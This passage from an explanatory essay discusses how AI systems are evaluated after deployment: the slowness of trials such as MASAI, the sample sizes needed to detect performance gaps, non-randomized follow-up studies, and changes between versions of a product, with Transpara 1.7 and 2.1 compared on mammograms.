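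Such trials are slow. MASAI enrolled its first participant in April 2021, and its main result was published in early 2026. Bean and colleagues published 16 months after they finished collecting data, and by then companies had replaced the models. A small trial can give an earlier warning. If a model succeeds 95% of the time alone and its users succeed 34% of the time, 30 users would be enough to reveal the gap, because the margin of error on their success rate would be about 17 points. Comparing AI users with a control group takes many more people. Detecting a 13-point difference would take over 200 people in each group.

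Evaluators can keep checking a system's results after it goes into use. This is easiest in weather forecasting, where forecasts can be compared with the actual weather within days. In breast screening, the European panel cites non-randomized studies in which AI support was associated with 17% and 18% more detected cancers, smaller increases than the 29% in MASAI. These studies are weaker evidence than MASAI because the women or clinics with AI may have differed from those without it, but they can show how a system performs in places that never took part in the trial.

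Follow-up matters particularly because the product can change after a trial. Users of Llama 4 Maverick got a different version from the one that had done well on the leaderboard, and hospitals can face a similar problem years later. MASAI tested version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* uses past mammograms to compare version 1.7 of what appears to be the same program with version 2.1. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the figure was almost the same in both versions, at 45.0% in the older and 44.5% in the newer.

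This kind of rerun takes few resources and can catch a version that has become worse, but it can't show how radiologists will respond to the new scores. The improvement was entirely in cancers that radiologists were already finding, so a hospital that installs version 2.1 shouldn't expect it to catch many more of the cancers radiologists miss.
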